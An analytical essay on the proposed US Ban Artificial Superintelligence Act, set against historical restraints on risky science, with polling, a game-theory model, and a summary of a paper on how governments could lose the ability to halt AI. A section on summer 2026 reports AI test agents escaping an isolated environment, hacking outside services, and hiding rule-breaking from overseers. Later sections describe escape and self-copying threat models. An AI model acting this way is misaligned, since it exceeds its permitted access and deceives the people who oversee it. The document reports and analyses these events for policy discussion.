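In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than feared.

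Asilomar is the best example of people noticing a danger before it hurt anyone. But the pause was short, researchers gave up little, and it ended with permission to continue. Most of them worked in public institutions, and a laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grant. Berg wrote in 2008 that this would be harder to repeat because many scientists now worked for companies. AI researchers have tried something similar. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office recalls in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that more than 1,000 technologists and scientists called on AI laboratories in 2023 to pause for at least six months. No leading laboratory did. Elon Musk signed the letter making that call and founded an AI company the same year.

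Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it. Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists, even though the United States has no federal law specifically against making one. The main reason is probably that few people want one. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, parents have safer ways to have children, and a cloned baby gives no country an advantage over its rivals. By contrast, companies and armies badly want powerful AI.

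The related ban on editing the genes of babies failed once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. Most other scientists condemned him, and the experiment directly affected only three children, the twins and a third born later. A society can survive an occasional violation with small effects, but it might not survive even one that produced an AI that spread copies of itself.

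The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had to restrain rival armies, and it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected otherwise but couldn't prove it, and the weapons programme continued for years. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described it, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

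The deadly accident at Sverdlovsk counts against the prevention view, because the programme continued when its owners could hide the cause. AI is easier to monitor during training, because an enormous data centre can't pass for a vaccine plant the way a weapons laboratory can. Once trained, however, a model is much easier to hide than a tank of anthrax.

### What the bill would ban

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading progressives, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill is an attempt to put the prevention view into law.

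| Type of AI | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Ban it permanently |
| Any system with a "precursor" trait | Ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying it, even inside a company |
| Other advanced AI | Pause development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules, then require its approval before public release |

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems that take more than 10^25 calculations to train. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 above that level in 2023. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced, permanent closure. The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban.

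The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The later press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains". Both versions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity. The change is an improvement, because a prosecutor could have argued that existing models already matched people at a broad range of tasks. But neither phrase makes clear whether the AI must be compared with an average person or the best expert.

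The precursor traits matter more in practice because a company would reach them before superintelligence. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) report that others include an AI's ability to hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people and modify its own functions.

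### The case against the bill

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. A system needs only one of the listed traits to be illegal, and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. This is a serious drafting problem, because nearly any capable language model can deceive someone, so the list conflicts with Casar's assurance that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. The sponsors could fix it by setting a level for each trait, such as how much of a laboratory's research an AI can do unaided.

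Reason also complains that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection is weaker, since governments already restrict plutonium because of what it could do.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, rejects a permanent ban by one country as too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He would accept a temporary pause, even for several years. He prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre would allow stronger systems once their developers had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that people could control them.

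The two approaches are more similar than they seem, because Congress could repeal a permanent ban, and a condition that nobody can meet has the same effect as a ban. Aguirre's version has a practical advantage, since it would give companies a reason to spend money on making AI controllable. It also leaves open the possibility that they will succeed.

Other critics are more concerned about the benefits people would lose by stopping. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, says that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower prices. Patients could die if a pause delayed a treatment. The size of the loss depends on how much of the benefit requires new models, since people could still do a great deal with existing ones.

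Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but warns about the regulator. It cites the losses of the Postal Service and the railway company Amtrak, while admitting that these don't prove an AI department would fail. Its better argument is that whoever ran the department could favour friendly companies or punish hostile ones, so a law against AI taking control could help a small group of people take control instead.

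The bill's supporters include several employees of AI companies. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who says superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But even some campaigners for regulation had reservations. Roll Call quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

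### Its chances in Congress

The Senate and House versions are both in committee. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, which improves the bill's prospects, but unfinished bills expire when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. If Congress passed it, President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

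Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. According to Reason, the evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. A law aimed only at recursive self-improvement would leave most uses of AI alone, but it would have to define the term, which the original bill mentions once without defining. Programmers at every AI company already use AI to write code, so lawmakers would need to decide how much AI assistance to allow.

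Britain has a similar proposal. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) links both countries' bills to growing fears that AI will escape human control. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speech in favour of the British bill, in which the speaker compared superintelligence to a rogue power inside the country's data centres. The firm also reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

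### What the public will support

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 71,390 signatures. The signatures show that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else, but signing takes almost no effort, and the total doesn't measure how many people disagree.

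Polls are better for that, although the wording makes a big difference. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters.

| What people considered | Result |
|---|---|
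| 2025: Superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never be developed | 64% agreed |
| 2026: A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| 2026: The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| 2026: Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
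| 2026: Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
| 2026: The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off-switch | 86% agreed, 6% disagreed |

Support for the ban fell from 63 to 21 percent when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Most voters apparently want AI controlled and will choose a ban only if the alternative is no regulation. Yet 82 percent of the same voters opposed building AI smarter than humans before companies could control it, which is close to the position in the 2025 statement. One explanation is that people accept better chatbots but not machines that outthink them. Another is that people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they hear no argument against it.

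Another weakness of the off-switch question is that it didn't specify what the switch would be. The AI Policy Institute lists several possibilities: controlling access to the chips, cutting off users' access to the model, or cutting power to the data centre. These differ greatly in cost, and none works on a stolen copy running elsewhere.

Both organisations campaign or advise on AI policy, and the 2026 survey used volunteers from online panels. But other evidence also shows growing concern. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent in April 2025. Landes counts about 45 ballot measures on data centres in the November elections and says about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services, so these votes are weak evidence of their views on superintelligence.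 They could still slow AI down if enough places refused to host data centres.

### The warnings of summer 2026

In late July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand AI agents took part. The agents were looking for the answers to their assignment, acknowledged to one another that they were breaking the rules, and tried to hide it. OpenAI later found that they had accessed four other services. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models entered real organisations' systems, and that a Meta model hacked another company. Anthropic raised its count to four in a September assessment.

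These incidents are almost exactly the kind of warning that the prevention view predicts. Machines escaped their controls, the companies admitted it, and nobody died. Sanders announced his bill within about six weeks and cited the incidents as a reason for it. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties also asked their leaders to speed up existing AI bills.

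They have not yet stopped anything. The bill is in committee, and Anthropic released a stronger model in November. Four months is a short time for Congress, and the biologists took about seven months to get from their first appeal to Asilomar. But unlike the biologists, the companies didn't pause while they waited for rules.

The warnings were also easy to explain away. In Anthropic's cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation, and a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, which a company can fix and then carry on. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models ignored evidence that their surroundings were real. A series of small, repairable incidents could alarm people, or people could get used to them, as the characters in E. M. Forster's story got used to each new fault in the Machine.

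### Why rivals keep going

The main objection to the prevention view is that each company and country gains by continuing to develop AI while others do. A laboratory that stops alone loses customers and researchers to competitors, who may still build the dangerous system. The heads of two leading laboratories have effectively accepted this. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes that early in 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said much the same about slowing down.

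A simple model shows when such offers are believable. Suppose two countries each decide whether to stop or continue, and p is the chance that superintelligence escapes control and leaves both with nothing. The table gives one country's expected gain, in arbitrary units.

| | The rival stops | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| This country stops | 3 | 1 × (1 − p) |
| This country continues | 4 × (1 − p) | 2 × (1 − p) |

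If there is no danger, p is zero and a country gets more by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped. If p is above 25 percent, continuing alone is worth less than 3, so a country that knows its rival has stopped does better by stopping too. But a country whose rival continues still does better by continuing, because it faces the danger anyway.

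Greater fear therefore makes an agreement worth keeping, but doesn't make it safe to stop first, so each side has to be able to check what the other is doing. The exception is when a race makes the danger so much worse that a country would do better to stop even if the other didn't. If p were 50 percent with one country in the race and 80 percent with two, for example, joining would be worth 0.4 and staying out 0.5.

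Casar argues in Roll Call that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take. A national law can deal with competition between companies because it binds every company in the country, so none loses business to a local rival by obeying it. Competition with other countries is harder to deal with. Some critics in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, and they are right that a permanent pause would eventually use up any lead. But if the United States were a year ahead, it could pause for six months and still be six months ahead.

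Rival governments also share the motive that the prevention view relies on, since the Chinese Communist Party has no more reason than the American government to want machines to take power from it. But rulers who think they can control superintelligence will want it, and the country that expects to build it first has the least reason to stop.

### Trump, Xi and human control

For most of 2026, President Trump presented AI as a race. In June he signed an order asking developers to voluntarily share models with the government before release. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". A week later he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He added that America was ahead of China "by a lot", which is a reason to think it could pause briefly without losing its lead.

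In the same speech, Trump promised to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. It isn't clear that he meant what Casar wants to ban, since he has told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

His tone then changed. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave America far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg, though he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. He now accepts that AI has dangers but still rejects rules that would slow the leading companies down.

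Talks with China have moved a little further. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but the agreement didn't appear in any written statement.

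Such an agreement would address the danger in *The Terminator*, where a machine can launch missiles by itself. It wouldn't limit how capable AI becomes or how much of the economy it runs. An officer who approves a hundred machine recommendations an hour may take part in each decision without really controlling it. The incident channel is probably more useful for now, because it could help each government learn of a failure before a rumour makes it look like an attack.

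### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Politicians who change their minds late may no longer have the means to act. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from August, examines how this could happen. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. He starts from a plan for halting the most dangerous AI.

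Under this plan, governments would ban training that used more than a set amount of computing. They would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that would weaken the limit, and inspect one another's compliance. People could keep using existing AI unless it was dangerous enough to need restrictions, which would keep the cost of the plan down.

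The plan concentrates on training because training is easier to detect than running a model. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but just a few chips can run it afterwards. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to carry out the plan and rates how easily they could recover from each.

| Barnett's rating | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reversible | People learn to fool the chip monitors; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
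| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips spread too widely to track; new chips become hard to track; developers can train models across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics makes agreement harder |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better methods greatly reduce the computing needed; a new kind of AI makes the limit useless; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; such a model gets out; models that can run and copy themselves get out |

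Three of the four reversible problems are political, while all five in the last row involve knowledge or software. This is a serious difficulty for the prevention view. After a frightening incident, the public could change its mind and a government could accept inspections it had refused for years, but neither could make researchers forget a discovery or recall a file that thousands of people had downloaded.

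Better training methods could weaken a legal limit on training compute without anyone breaking the law. Estimates vary widely, but each year developers need between 3 and 60 times less computing to reach the same level of ability. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 calculations to train today, a hundred times the threshold in the Sanders bill. Developers could train an equally capable model without crossing the threshold after about four years at the slower rate, or about 13 months at the faster one. The limit therefore has to fall over time, and inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips.

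The bill would also have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Barnett explains that this may come too late, because training a large model already involves making many copies, and the best openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Even if a company deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove this to a foreign government, since no one has solved the problem of proving that a model is gone. It is therefore much safer to prevent the training.

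Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is broad enough to include both AI that could cause a catastrophe itself and AI that can substantially help to develop such a system. Given how much of Anthropic's research its own models now lead, some existing models may already meet this definition or be close to it. A government that took the definition literally would already need to monitor how companies use their models, the harder job that the plan was meant to avoid.

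Models that could run without human help, obtain their own computers and copy themselves would be harder still to stop. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation has examined extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high above the ground to disable electronics. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough, because some data centres are shielded. Such measures would also do enormous damage to the people they were supposed to protect.

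Dependence is rated "difficult", which seems right. The NASA team asked in 1980 whether Americans could unplug the computers that paid their pensions, and AI could soon do far more than those computers did. But a ban on new models wouldn't have to take away the ones people rely on. It would be politically easiest to pass while existing AI was useful and still safe to keep.

Some means of controlling AI are still available. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing is in relatively few large data centres. There is also a precedent for inspections between enemies, since the Americans and the Soviets let each other check their nuclear sites under the START treaties. Copies of an AI model are harder to count than missiles, but data centres are large and use a lot of power, so satellites and electricity records could help inspectors find them.

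Barnett recommends measures that would preserve these advantages without halting AI now. Governments could require chips to report their location, limit exports of chip-making equipment, and make companies disclose dangerous abilities and incidents. They could also encourage small customers to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips. Renting would make the chips easier to track, but it would give a few cloud companies more power over everyone else, a drawback that Barnett largely overlooks.

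The ratings are one researcher's judgements, without probabilities. Barnett also admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. People may not notice when they lose the chance to stop. That uncertainty is a weak reason to destroy machines that have harmed nobody, as Butler's Erewhonians did, but a better one to count chips and prepare inspections, which governments could abandon later if the danger turned out to be small.
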